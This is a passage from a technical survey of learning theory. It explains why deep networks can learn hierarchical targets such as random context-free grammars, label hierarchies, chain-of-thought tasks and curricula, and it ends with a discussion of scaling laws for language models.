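This fails if every patch occurs equally often with every label. Suppose 0 becomes 00 or 11, and 1 becomes 01 or 10, at every level. The label is then the parity of the whole string, and no single patch gives any information about it. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks with layers that matched the tree on larger grammars that also lacked any correlation between single patches and labels. The error stayed close to random guessing even when the training set contained more than 90% of the strings the grammar could produce, particularly with more than two symbols in the alphabet.

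### How many examples deep networks need

With randomly chosen rules, deep networks did learn. Cagnetta and colleagues used ordinary SGD on all layers at once, with the output scaled so that the features keep changing even in very wide networks. They trained two kinds of network. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch, with L + 1 layers whose patches matched those of the grammar. The other was a fully connected network with more than L layers and no built-in knowledge of the tree. They counted a grammar as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error of random guessing. For both kinds, this took about

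n·m^L

examples, where n is the number of labels. The size of the alphabet made no difference. Because d = s^L, the factor m^L equals d raised to the power log m/log s, which is polynomial in the length of the input for any fixed m and s. With pairs and eight rules per symbol, it is d^3.

Comparing signal with noise explains the formula. Suppose a grammar has three levels, eight labels, eight symbols in each alphabet, and eight rules per symbol, each replacing the symbol with a pair. A label can lead to 64 pairs in the first position through 8^3 = 512 sequences of rule choices, so each pair can arise in eight ways on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number of ways varies between labels by about √8, or 35% of the average. That variation is the signal that distinguishes one group of synonyms from another.

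With P training examples, each combination of a label and a first pair occurs about P/(8 × 64) times. The relative sampling error is one over the square root of that count, so it falls to 35% when each combination occurs about eight times. This requires P = 8 × 64 × 8 = 4,096 examples, which equals n·m^L for these values.

The correlation with the label weakens by a factor of about √m with each level down the tree, so the input patches are the hardest to sort. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) also finds that the lowest level of rules determines how much data supervised learning needs. Enough examples to learn that level are more than enough to learn the levels above it.

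Measurements inside the trained networks support this account. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced patches with synonyms and compared the resulting change in each layer's output with the change from switching to an unrelated input. The outputs became insensitive to synonym replacements at about n·m^L examples, the same number at which the test error dropped. The networks stopped distinguishing synonyms at every level of the grammar at about that point, with each level's synonyms merging one layer higher in the network than those of the level below. The researchers also showed mathematically that, when data are plentiful, one gradient step gives synonyms the same representation in a simplified two-layer network that sees only a single patch. They did not prove that gradient descent trains the whole deep network.

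### How many examples shallow networks need

Cagnetta and colleagues found that two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of strings the grammar can produce,

n·m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

They had to be trained on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs before they could classify the rest. The table compares the two formulas for pairs, with eight labels, eight symbols and eight rules per symbol.

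| Levels | Input length | Deep networks, n·m^L | All strings, n·m^(d−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 32 | 262,144 | 7.9 × 10^28 |

Each doubling of the input length multiplies the first number by eight and squares the second. But the experiment with two-layer networks covered only two-level grammars built from pairs. The researchers varied the alphabet size v and set n and m equal to it. The deep formula then gives v^3 and the shallow one v^4, so the experiment supports a gap that grows with the alphabet. The much larger gaps in the lower rows are extrapolations.

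Ren and colleagues quote the requirement for shallow networks as m^(s^L), or m^d. This agrees with the original formula for pairs when n = m, but not for larger patches. With patches of three, three levels, three labels, three symbols and nine rules per symbol, for example, the inputs have 27 letters. The original formula then gives 3 × 9^13, about 7.6 × 10^12, which is every possible string. The formula m^d gives 9^27, about 5.8 × 10^25, far more than the number of possible strings. Under both formulas, the requirement grows exponentially with the length of the input.

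Depth alone did not remove this exponential growth. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks whose architecture matched the tree in the lazy regime, where the features barely change, and the amount of data needed still grew exponentially with d.

### Earlier work on trees

The idea that deep learning suits data with a tree-shaped origin is older than the random hierarchy model. Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, studied objects related like species in an evolutionary tree. Each object has a string of letters, similar to DNA. Each letter is a copy of the parent's letter with probability λ and random otherwise. A label such as "dog" applies to one node of the tree and all its descendants. The learner sees the strings of all the present-day objects but the labels of only a few, and has to label the rest.

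Mossel's algorithm compares strings to find close relatives, estimates the strings of their common ancestors, and repeats this one generation further back. If every node has b children, it works even when λ is only slightly above 1/b, provided the alphabet is large enough and the strings are long enough. Mossel compared it with algorithms that use the labelled data only through summary counts, such as how often each letter occurs in each position for each label. When λ is below 1/√b, these algorithms hardly do better than guessing, however much computing time they have. With four children per node, Mossel's algorithm therefore has a provable advantage for λ between about 1/4 and 1/2.

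This is a separation between algorithms, not between deep and shallow networks. Mossel's tree also connects the training examples to one another, while each example in the random hierarchy model has its own tree of hidden symbols. Mossel left open whether the usual training methods of deep learning could recover such trees.

*A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2018) came closer to ordinary training. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that images are generated level by level, from coarse to fine, and trained a convolutional network one layer at a time. Each stage used gradient updates on a two-layer network, followed by a simple clustering algorithm. They proved that this method works under their assumptions, which they did not consider realistic for natural images. On CIFAR photographs, their results were "in the same ballpark" as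 those of standard training.

Ren and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Song Mei of a model similar to the random hierarchy model. Mei showed that deep networks can carry out belief propagation, a procedure that moves up the tree from the inputs, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is at each node. This shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether gradient descent finds them.

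### A proof for layerwise training

Ren and colleagues answered that question for the random hierarchy model in 2026, using only strings and labels. Their convolutional network has L layers, one for each level of the grammar. Each layer divides its input into patches of size s and turns each patch into a vector, using the same weights for every patch. To do this, it applies a fixed, random nonlinear map, multiplies by a trained weight matrix, and rescales the result so that its entries add up to 1.

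Training starts with the layer closest to the input, which learns to predict the label from the first patch of the string without using the rest of the network. Its weights are then frozen, and the next layer learns to predict the label from its own first patch, and so on up the tree. Each stage is a ridge regression, which has a single best solution that gradient descent finds easily.

Each layer learns from only the first patch, but the same rules apply in every position, so what it learns is useful for the other patches too. The top layer has just one patch, which covers the entire string. Cagnetta and colleagues had also calculated that, for a single gradient step, averaging over all patches would weaken the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it would not reduce the number of examples needed.

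A regression that predicts labels from patches minimizes squared error by outputting the probability of each label given the patch. In the small grammar, the bottom layer would learn to output (1, 0) for ab and ca, (1/2, 1/2) for bb and ac, and (0, 1) for cc and ba. The string acab then becomes the two vectors (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0).

The vector (1/2, 1/2) is useless for predicting the label, but the next layer can use it as a name for the hidden symbol q because no other symbol has the same vector. The name works in other positions even if the vector is not a correct prediction there. In the second position, for example, r rather than q leaves the label undecided, but the layer still outputs (1/2, 1/2) for q. Recovering the original hidden symbols would be impossible in general, because renaming them would not change the data.

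### Keeping the clusters apart

The bottom layer estimates these probabilities from a finite number of examples, so its outputs are slightly inaccurate. Higher up, the vectors for one symbol also vary slightly with the synonyms that appeared below it. The outputs for each hidden symbol therefore form a tight cluster. The clusters may be close together, because the label probabilities differ by only about m^(−ℓ/2) for patches ℓ levels below the label. With m = 8 rules per symbol, the differences are about 0.04 three levels below the label.

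The random nonlinear map at the start of the next layer pulls them apart. It consists of random Fourier features, which are the cosines and sines of random combinations of the inputs. If h and h′ are two inputs to this map, the inner product of their features is approximately

exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is a distance that the designer chooses. Suppose that two clusters are 0.1 apart, that points in the same cluster are within 0.001 of each other, and that σ = 0.02. The inner product is then about 0.999 for two points in the same cluster and 0.000004 for points in different clusters. After the map, all versions of the same patch have nearly the same features, while different patches have features that are almost at right angles.

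This makes the next regression close to filling in a table with one entry per patch. The layer estimates each entry from the training examples for that patch, so the estimate's accuracy depends mainly on how many of those examples there are. Errors from the layer below have little effect as long as the clusters stay tight and separate. In the proof, the accuracy a layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy wanted from the layer above. Requiring an error a thousand times smaller in one layer therefore tightens the requirement on the layer below only slightly, and errors do not build up over many layers.

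The layer at level ℓ needs a number of examples proportional to m^ℓ, up to smaller factors. With m = 8 and three levels, the layers need examples in the ratio 512 : 64 : 8, so the bottom layer uses almost 90% of them. The total is m^((1+o(1))·L), where o(1) goes to zero as the input gets longer. This matches the growth that Cagnetta and colleagues measured and predicted. The width of the network and the number of gradient steps are also polynomial.

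The theorem still describes growth rates rather than giving a practical guarantee. In the case with eight labels, eight symbols, eight rules, pairs and three levels, the experiments suggest that about 4,096 examples are needed. The proof's bound has an additional factor of V²m²sL, where V is the size of the alphabet. Even with its constants and all other factors set to 1, the bound is 12.6 million examples, for a grammar that can produce only 17 million strings. The required width is even less realistic, at more than 10^16 random features per layer, ignoring constants.

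### Three conditions for training one layer at a time

Ren and colleagues drew a more general principle from the proof. They argue that training one layer at a time should work for a target composed of simpler functions if the label is correlated with the lower-level parts, the signal those parts receive is clean, and their features are identifiable.

In the random hierarchy model, most patches make some labels more likely than others. The bottom layer can learn from this correlation before the layers above it have learned anything. Parities lack such correlations, as do the grammars from which Cagnetta and colleagues removed them. Citing Li and Mossel's work on noise-sensitive trees, Ren and colleagues say that even deep networks may struggle without such a correlation.

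A clean signal means that a lower layer, trained to predict the label, does not learn distorted features by fitting parts of the target that higher layers should learn. Stacked quadratic targets violate this condition, so they need backward feature correction. In the random hierarchy model, the structure of the data prevents this distortion. Once we know which patch a vector represents, the small variations within its cluster carry no further information about the label, so fitting them would not improve the regression.

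Identifiability means that a layer that predicts well must also have learned features that the next layer can use. This can fail for the sum x1^4 + x2^4 from the previous section, because two neurons can produce exactly the right sum from the wrong parts. In the random hierarchy model, the condition requires different hidden symbols to have noticeably different label probabilities. If symbols p and q had the same label probabilities, the bottom layer would merge them, and no later layer could tell them apart.

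These conditions are informal, and their exact meaning depends on the problem. Ren and colleagues present them as sufficient for layerwise training but do not claim they are necessary. They also apply the conditions to a second family of targets, deep quadratic functions of binary inputs, where the signal is clean because different parts of the target are uncorrelated.

### What the theorem assumes about the grammar

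The theorem applies to any unambiguous grammar, random or not, in which no possible first patch is too rare and different hidden symbols have sufficiently different label probabilities. Ren and colleagues proved that random rules meet these requirements with high probability when the number of rules and the size of the alphabet grow like log d and the number of levels grows like log d/log log d. For this proof, they drew the rules so that every symbol is equally likely to come first in a patch.

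A tree with L levels has s^L inputs, so the target's depth is at most logarithmic in the input length. When s = 2, for example, a tree with 1,024 inputs has ten levels. Logarithmic depth is still much greater than the theorem on stacked quadratic functions allows, but it excludes targets of polynomial depth.

The designer also has to know the branching factor s, so that the network's patches line up with the grammar's. Real sentences aren't divided into groups of equal size. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars in which a symbol can produce either two or three symbols. With three levels, a string can have from 8 to 27 letters, and the learner isn't given the boundaries between patches. The same letters can also have more than one reading, as in "the complex houses", where "houses" may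 be a noun or a verb.

Their algorithm measures how strongly each pair of neighbouring letters correlates with the label, averaged over all positions. In the limit of a large alphabet, pairs that come from one hidden symbol have much stronger correlations than pairs that are neighbours by accident. The algorithm keeps the strongly correlated pairs and groups them by their pattern of correlations. It then does the same for triples, after subtracting the part of each correlation that comes from pairs inside the triple. Parley and colleagues proved that this recovers the rules if the correlations are known exactly, and they calculated how many examples are enough to estimate the correlations.

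They conjecture that deep networks need about the same amount of data. If pairs and triples are equally likely, this is proportional to

8^(L−1) · v · m_3 · m_2^(L−1),

where v is the size of the alphabet and m_2 and m_3 are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules per symbol. In experiments with two and three levels, convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, both followed the predicted growth. A network with separate filters for pairs and triples needed far fewer examples than the transformer at three levels, but its requirement grew at the same rate. No one has proved that gradient descent carries out the steps of this algorithm, and Parley and colleagues regard a full mathematical description of gradient descent in deep networks as "well beyond the state of the field".

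Ren and colleagues avoid that difficulty by freezing each layer before training the next. The networks in the 2023 experiments had all their layers trained together and needed about n·m^L examples. Joint training therefore seems to work on these grammars too, but the theorem does not cover it.

There is also no proof that shallow networks fail. The theorem confirms the half of the 2023 conjecture about deep networks. The half about shallow networks rests on the experiments with two-level grammars and on heuristic arguments. Proving it would require showing either that no shallow network of polynomial size can represent these functions, or that training cannot find one that does. Mossel asked a similar question in 2016, whether every polynomial-size network much shallower than the tree has essentially no correlation with the result of belief propagation.

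## Supplying the intermediate answers: label hierarchies, curricula and written-out steps

Ren and colleagues point out that the random hierarchy model would be easy to learn if the training data included the hidden symbols, because a learner could then read off the rules directly. In several theorems about harder targets, the training data similarly include the answers to intermediate steps, or to easier versions of the same problem, as well as the final answers. Gradient descent can then provably learn targets as deep as any efficient learner could handle. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these include targets that no efficient algorithm can learn from final answers alone.

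### A hierarchy of labels

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, ICML 2026) studies training data in which every example comes with all n of its yes-or-no labels. Some labels are simple functions of the input. The rest are arranged in levels above these, and each is a simple function of labels from lower levels. The learning algorithm is not given a label's level or the list of other labels it depends on.

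Adding two binary numbers is a good example. The carry out of each column is 1 if at least two of three digits are 1, namely the two digits in that column and the carry into it. A learner that sees only the two numbers and the last carry has to discover the whole calculation at once. If the labels include every carry, each one is just a majority vote of three known values. (The digits themselves also have to be among the labels, because labels above the first level can depend only on other labels.)

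A simple function here is a polynomial threshold function, which is the sign of a polynomial. Yes is +1 and no is −1, and for each label f there must be a polynomial p of degree at most K with

p(x)·f(x) ≥ 1

for every possible input x. The coefficients of p must also have norm at most M, because otherwise we could satisfy the inequality by multiplying a polynomial with tiny values by a huge number. For the majority of a, b and c, the polynomial (a + b + c − abc)/2 equals the label exactly, so K = 3 and M = 1. Any function of K binary labels qualifies with M = 1.

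Daniely proved that if K is constant, layerwise SGD on a residual network learns all n labels with polynomial data, time and network size, for any input distribution. The designer needs to know K, M and the number of levels, but not the hierarchy. An extended version covers images and text, where each position has its own labels, which can depend on lower-level labels at nearby positions.

### How each layer builds on the last

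Each layer of the network receives a list h of n numbers and computes

h + W·σ(R·h + b),

where σ is a bounded activation such as the sigmoid. R and b are random and never change, so training adjusts only W. Because W starts at zero, an untrained layer passes its input on unchanged. (The first layer has no shortcut, since it has to turn d inputs into n numbers.) At the end, a fixed rotation turns the n numbers into predictions for the n labels.

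Training starts with the layer nearest the input and moves up. While one layer trains, all the layers above it pass its output along, so the network's predictions are the previous predictions plus a linear combination of random features. Fitting that combination is an easy convex problem, as it is with fixed random features, but here the features are computed from the previous predictions rather than the original input. With enough random neurons, a layer can approximate any low-degree polynomial of those predictions.

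The first layer therefore learns the labels that are simple functions of the input. Its predictions have the right sign but may be well short of +1 or −1, which can give the next level's result the wrong sign. Suppose a and b are +1 and c is −1, so their majority is +1, and the current predictions are 0.3, 0.3 and −1. The majority polynomial, (a + b + c − abc)/2, then gives (0.3 + 0.3 − 1 + 0.09)/2 = −0.155.

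Daniely's solution is to sharpen the predictions over many more layers before the next level is learned. The proof uses the polynomial

1.5x − 0.5x³,

which leaves −1, 0 and 1 unchanged and moves every value in between away from 0. Applying it repeatedly to 0.3 gives 0.44, 0.61, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.996. This polynomial also has a low degree, so a layer of random neurons can imitate it.

The loss keeps falling as predictions get closer to +1 or −1, even after they have the right sign. Each layer finds nearly the best combination of its features, so it reduces the loss at least about as much as an approximate version of this polynomial would, even though the algorithm doesn't specify the polynomial. Once the predictions for one level are close enough to +1 or −1, the labels on the next level are polynomial threshold functions of those predictions. The next layer learns these labels, and the process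 repeats.

Layerwise training works here, unlike on the stacked quadratic targets, because every label has its own training signal. Ren and colleagues note that the signal is clean "almost trivially" when training includes the intermediate results.

### Depth, width and error

The bounds depend on two more numbers. The tolerance ξ is how far a prediction can be from +1 or −1 without spoiling the next level, and B is the largest value that the polynomials can take. Let γ be 1/32 of the smaller of 1/B and ξ. For r levels and m training examples, the number of layers D must be greater than

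r·(ln(8m/ξ)/γ + 1),

with the fraction rounded up. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each layer needs about

q = (M + 1)^4 · n^(2K) / γ^(2K+4)

neurons, and the probability of getting at least one of the n labels wrong is at most about D²·n·q/m.

Take 100 labels, no more than 100 inputs, K = 2, M = 1 and a million examples. Daniely's general formulas give B = 202 and

ξ = 1/(2KM·(n + 1)^((K+1)/2)) = 1/(4 × 101^1.5) ≈ 1/4,060.

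So γ is about 1/130,000 and ln(8m/ξ) is about 24.2, which means that every level of the hierarchy needs about 3.1 million layers.

If each label depends on at most two simpler ones, a more careful calculation gives ξ = 1/8 and B = 3. Then γ is 1/256, the logarithm is 18.0, and each level needs about 4,600 layers. Both calculations also double M from 1 to 2, which affects the width.

| | General constants | Each label depends on at most two others |
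|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ξ | 1/4,060 | 1/8 |
| Layers per level | 3.1 million | 4,600 |
| Neurons per layer | More than 10^50 | More than 10^29 |
| Examples needed before the error bound drops below 1, for one level | More than 10^65 | More than 10^38 |

With a million examples, the error bound is far above 1 in both cases, so it guarantees nothing. Daniely says the bounds are probably far from optimal. For example, 20 exact applications of the sharpening polynomial take a prediction from 0.001 to within 0.0001 of 1. The proof needs many more layers because it assumes that each layer improves the prediction by only about the smallest amount the polynomial could anywhere in the relevant range. But γ cannot exceed 1/32, so even with the best possible constants the theorem requires about 500 layers per level for a million examples.

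### Reaching polynomial depth

Giving every gate a label turns any circuit of polynomial size into a hierarchy. If each gate has at most K inputs, each label is a simple function of earlier ones, and the theorem applies however deep the circuit is. The network then computes the value of every gate, including the circuit's output.

This is how Daniely's family reaches polynomial depth. Logarithmic depth is enough for all the earlier families, and depth two is enough for all but one of them, the composed permutations described below. Some of the new targets need polynomial depth if, as is believed but not proved, some polynomial-size circuits have no much shallower equivalent. Long addition does not need it, because cleverly designed circuits can compute all the carries in a few layers.

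### Labels from random majority votes

Real datasets do not contain a label for every gate of a circuit, so Daniely considers a less direct source of labels, called a "brain dump". A circuit models the brain of a person who labels data and is only partly aware of their own reasoning. The circuit has r layers of d gates, and each gate depends on K gates in the layer below. Each label is the majority vote of k randomly chosen gates from one layer, where k is odd and each gate's vote is randomly kept or reversed.

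Suppose a layer has 100 gates and each label is a majority vote of three of them. After allowing for reversals, a label agrees with each of its three gates 75% of the time. With 10,000 labels, a typical gate takes part in about 300, of which about 225 agree with it and 75 disagree. The difference is 150, while random variation is only about 15, so adding up the votes a gate took part in reveals its value almost with certainty.

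So each gate is close to a weighted sum of the labels for its layer. Each label for the next layer is a majority vote of functions of K gates, so it is a polynomial threshold function of degree K in the current layer's labels. The labels therefore form a learnable hierarchy, even though the learner is not given the gates' values.

The reconstruction requires many labels. For it to work on every possible input at once, the number of labels per layer has to grow faster than k²·d·log N, where N is the number of possible inputs. With 100 gates per layer, votes of three and all 2^100 binary inputs, this expression is about 62,000. The labeller doesn't have to know which gates matter, but has to supply hundreds of labels for each one. The coefficient bound M also grows like k·d^K, which is 30,000 in this example with K = 2, and the network's width depends on M⁴.

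The random choice of votes is also essential, because if a labeller never used certain gates, the labels would contain no direct information about them. Daniely suggests studying more general models of a partly self-aware teacher and uses the theorem in a broader argument about why human teaching makes deep learning possible.

### What Daniely's theorem leaves out

The strongest assumption is that each example comes with all of its positive labels. In practice, someone may label a photograph "dog" without labelling it "animal". Daniely says it is straightforward to show that some efficient algorithm can learn these hierarchies from one positive label per example, but it is an open problem whether gradient descent on a neural network can.

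The theorem also requires layerwise training. Daniely expects joint training to use data more efficiently, because higher layers could start using a feature as soon as it was good enough, without waiting for a lower layer to finish refining it. The loss is unusual because it becomes infinite if a prediction has the wrong sign or a magnitude greater than 1. The network must pass exactly as many numbers between layers as there are labels, and its final matrix must be a rotation or reflection.

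### Written-out steps

Intermediate answers can also be part of the text that a model learns to produce. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can use everything written so far to predict the next one. If the training text includes the steps of a calculation, the model learns to write out its own steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. In an early experiment by Nye and colleagues, writing out intermediate calculations raised a model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers from about 35% to more than 99%.

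In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave what they describe as the first proof that neural networks can learn an otherwise unlearnable problem when given intermediate labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had shown in 2017 that such labels can make the gradient much more informative, but they had not proved that training then succeeds.

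Wies and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time using the same weights at every step. The sequence contains the input, the intermediate results and the final answer. If each result is a simple function of a constant number of earlier entries, SGD learns the task with polynomial width, data and time. With enough intermediate results, SGD can learn every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time.

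During training, the network predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, a method known as teacher forcing. On new inputs, it must rely on its own earlier answers, which may be wrong. However, the final answer can be wrong only if the network would get at least one step wrong when given the correct earlier steps. If there are 100 steps and the network gets each wrong in this way on 0.01% of inputs, the final answer is wrong on at most 1% of them.

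If the written-out steps count as depth, this result reached polynomial depth four years before Daniely's, which concerns depth in the network's layers. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that even a linear model can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if it is trained to predict the next token of text that includes the steps. The text provides the intermediate results that a deep network would compute in its layers. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a target needs its length complexity.

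Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that when a model applies the same rule at every step, the number of examples needed can be independent of the length of the chain. In long addition, for instance, every column uses the same rule for the carry, so a single example with many columns shows that rule many times. They also describe a simple class of rules that can carry out any computation. An efficient algorithm can learn these rules when the training data show the steps.

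### Parity as a series of small products

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, worked out in detail how gradient descent uses the steps. They divide the target, the parity of k unknown inputs out of d, where k is a power of 2, into products of two values. For k = 8, the first four products each combine two inputs, the next two combine those results, and the last gives the final answer. The training data include all seven products.

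The model is a one-layer transformer. At each step, an attention mechanism takes a weighted average of the inputs and earlier results, and training adjusts the weights. A fixed function φ then turns the average into the answer for that step. Since φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1, φ turns the average of two values a and b, each 1 or −1, into their product ab. The network therefore only has to learn which two values to average.

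Multiplying the two values in a pair by the label for that step gives 1 in every example if the pair is correct, but averages close to zero if it is wrong, typically about 0.003 in size with 100,000 examples. The gradient therefore identifies the correct pairs for all steps at once. With teacher forcing and slightly more than d² examples, one gradient update is enough to learn the whole parity. Without the intermediate labels, a learner looking for 32 relevant inputs out of 64 would have 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets to choose from.

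Kim and Suzuki also proved a lower bound for gradient methods that use only the final labels, assuming each gradient contains a small worst-case error. These methods need more than polynomially many steps when they have exponentially many examples. If the number of examples is polynomial, the bound rules out only certain polynomial numbers of steps, so it is much weaker than the best results on parity for exact averages.

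Training without teacher forcing is harder because the model computes each step from its own earlier outputs, which may be wrong. A version of the theorem still guarantees success after log₂ k updates, or five for k = 32. The training procedure groups the steps into levels and uses extra random inputs to detect levels the model has not yet learned, which keeps their meaningless outputs from affecting later steps. The loss still compares every step with its correct answer.

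In experiments with 64 inputs, 32 of them relevant, a model trained only on final answers made no progress. A model that generated its own steps without the check learned some of them but never improved its final answer. A model trained with teacher forcing solved the task, and so did one that generated its own steps with the check, which learned one level after another. All the designs relied on knowing how the problem divides into products, and φ already performed the multiplication.

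### Learning from easier problems

A curriculum supplies intermediate answers by giving the learner easier problems with their final answers, rather than by labelling the steps of a hard problem. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that this can reduce the resources needed for learning from exponential to polynomial.

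The task resembles answering a question by combining facts in a text with facts the reader already knows. Suppose we read that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, we also have to know that quarterbacks play football. In the mathematical version, there are N items, and each fact is a permutation, a table that sends each item to an item, with no two sent to the same one. Starting from a given item, the learner looks it up in a hidden table, looks up the result in a table supplied with the input, and repeats this k times. The hidden tables are the same in every example, and the learner has to discover them.

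A transformer can compute the answer after k steps with log₂ k + 1 layers, so sixteen steps take five layers. Each step is a hidden lookup followed by a supplied one. The first layer learns single steps, the second joins two of them into a double step, and each further layer doubles the length again.

Representing the answer is much easier than learning it from 16-step examples alone. About kN·log N examples contain enough information to determine the hidden tables. But Wang and colleagues proved that for a statistical query learner that sees only k-step examples, either the number of queries or their precision must grow exponentially with k. As with parities, partial solutions have almost no correlation with the final answer, so a learner gets almost no signal from finding one hidden table while the others are wrong.

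With a curriculum, the model trains first on one-step questions, then on questions with two steps, four steps and so on. Each stage consists of one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the weights that produce the answer. For k steps and N items, each stage uses about k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 16 steps and five items, that is about a billion.

The first stage works because the answers reveal the hidden tables. Suppose the first hidden table sends item 2 to item 5. The answer to a one-step question about item 2 is then always the entry for item 5 in the first supplied table. It never matches another entry in that table, and matches entries in the other supplied tables only by chance. Gradient descent therefore trains the model to look up item 5 whenever the question is about item 2. In later stages, the same kind of match lets gradient descent train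 each layer to join two shorter chains that the model has already learned.

Wang and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for training on all the lengths together, so the designer doesn't have to present the questions in order. An untrained layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, so its output contains no useful information, and the layers above receive almost no gradient. The layers therefore learn one after another, even though the algorithm updates the attention weights in every layer at once. This is one of the few results on deep networks where joint training produces the right order by itself.

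Their experiments support both theorems. A five-layer model learned 16-step questions with the staged curriculum, and a four-layer model learned eight-step questions from the mixture. A more standard transformer, with ordinary learned components and trained with the Adam optimizer, learned four-step questions from a mixture of one-, two- and four-step examples but not from four-step examples alone.

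The proofs simplify the transformer. In each attention layer, the value matrix determines what information is copied from the position the layer attends to. Wang and colleagues fixed these matrices to the correct pattern, which contains no information about the hidden tables. If the matrices started at zero, their average gradient would also be zero, so learning them would require a different starting point or different data. The analysis also assumes that k is a power of 2.

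### Who supplies the answers

In one sense, intermediate labels only move the learning problem to whoever supplies them. If the labels include every step and each depends on at most two others, a simple program can find the rules without a neural network. It repeatedly looks for labels that can be calculated from at most two inputs or labels it has already learned. With 100 inputs and 100 labels, there are at most 19,900 pairs to check for each label and 16 possible rules for each pair. About 220,000 examples are enough to keep the total error over all 100 labels below 1%, with high probability. Daniely's bound for gradient descent requires more than 10^38. The labelled problem is therefore not hard, and the theorem is interesting because it shows that a network can find the hierarchy by gradient descent.

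These theorems don't help when nobody can calculate the intermediate results. Cryptographic functions are the clearest example. Someone who has the key to a pseudorandom function could label every gate in the circuit that computes it, which would make the function easy to learn, but those labels would reveal the secret.

Still, supplying answers is often much easier than supplying a method. Someone who labels wheels and windows in photographs does not have to explain how to recognise them, or know which labels a network will use to recognise cars. The labels are also needed only during training. A curriculum requires even less, because each easy problem comes with only its own answer, but the easy problems have to cover the parts of the hard one. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the shorter questions start from every point in the chain, so together they reveal all the hidden tables.

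For staircases and the random hierarchy model, nobody has to supply the intermediate answers, because the final label already correlates with the simpler parts. Daniely proposes extending the theory of label hierarchies to single functions of this kind, where learning a simple version of the target makes the full version easier to learn.

A model might also supply the answers itself, by solving easier problems and combining the results into labels for harder ones. According to *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), this works only if the answers to the easier problems are reliable, the method of combining them is valid, and the resulting labels cover enough of the harder problems. Combining more answers requires each one to be more reliable. If each of ten answers is correct 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are correct only about 90% of the time.

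Sorting problems by size does not guarantee that they are sorted by difficulty either. *Compositional Self-Improvement* notes that a short addition in which a carry passes through many columns may be harder than a longer one with few carries. A model that had learned only short additions without long carries would then produce unreliable labels for the cases it most needed to learn.

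## Whether hierarchy explains the success of deep learning

Researchers often explain the success of deep learning by saying that real tasks are hierarchical, with complicated things made of simpler parts, and that each layer of a network can combine features from the layer below into more complex ones. Ren and colleagues call this a common heuristic and regard proving it as one of the central goals of the theory. The theorems on staircases, grammars and label hierarchies show that training can exploit some kinds of hierarchy. But photographs and sentences may not have those kinds, and ordinary training may succeed for other reasons.

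### Labels as pieces of human reasoning

Daniely looks for the source of the hierarchy in the people who supply the training data. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to program computers to recognise a car by writing down the steps a human brain takes. This failed, partly because people are largely unaware of those steps. Machine learning used examples instead, and the usual account is that networks learned to recognise objects from scratch.

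Daniely thinks this story is misleading. People have labelled wheels, windows and simple shapes as well as cars, and each label reveals a little about how a person recognises things. A large and varied set of labels therefore falls between a program and a list of final answers. Daniely extends the argument to language models. In building the internet, people produced an enormous number of implicit labels, from very simple to very complex, and the models trained on them.

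The theorem on label hierarchies gives this argument some mathematical support by showing that intermediate labels can make an otherwise intractable target learnable. But the theorem requires every example to come with all of its labels, and examples on the internet don't. A photograph might be captioned "our new car", while most of the information about wheels accompanies other photographs.

Some successful networks also had no human teacher. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, learned from games against itself. Daniely's argument could still be right about language and vision, but it can't fully explain the success of deep learning.

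### Predicting how fast language models improve

Matthieu Wyart, Francesco Cagnetta and their collaborators approach the question as physicists. They start with a simplified model of data, such as the random hierarchy model, work out what it implies about measurable quantities, and measure those quantities in real data.

Their most precise test concerns scaling laws. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. As the amount of training text grows, the loss falls roughly as a power of that amount, a pattern companies use to plan training. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gave the first theory to predict the exponent for a modern language model, calculating it from two properties of the text.

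One property is how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the lowest loss that any predictor could reach by looking at the previous n tokens. It falls towards a floor H_∞ roughly as

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The other is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. For each pair of tokens, we count how often the second appears n places after the first, and subtract how often it would by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting table, which measures its strongest pattern, shrinks roughly as n^(−β).

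With P tokens of training text, these counts have a sampling error of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance n\* at which the signal and the error are equal:

n\*^(−β) = 1/√P, so n\* = P^(1/(2β)).

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the value of H_n at n = n\*, which gives

loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column of the table follows from the predicted exponent.

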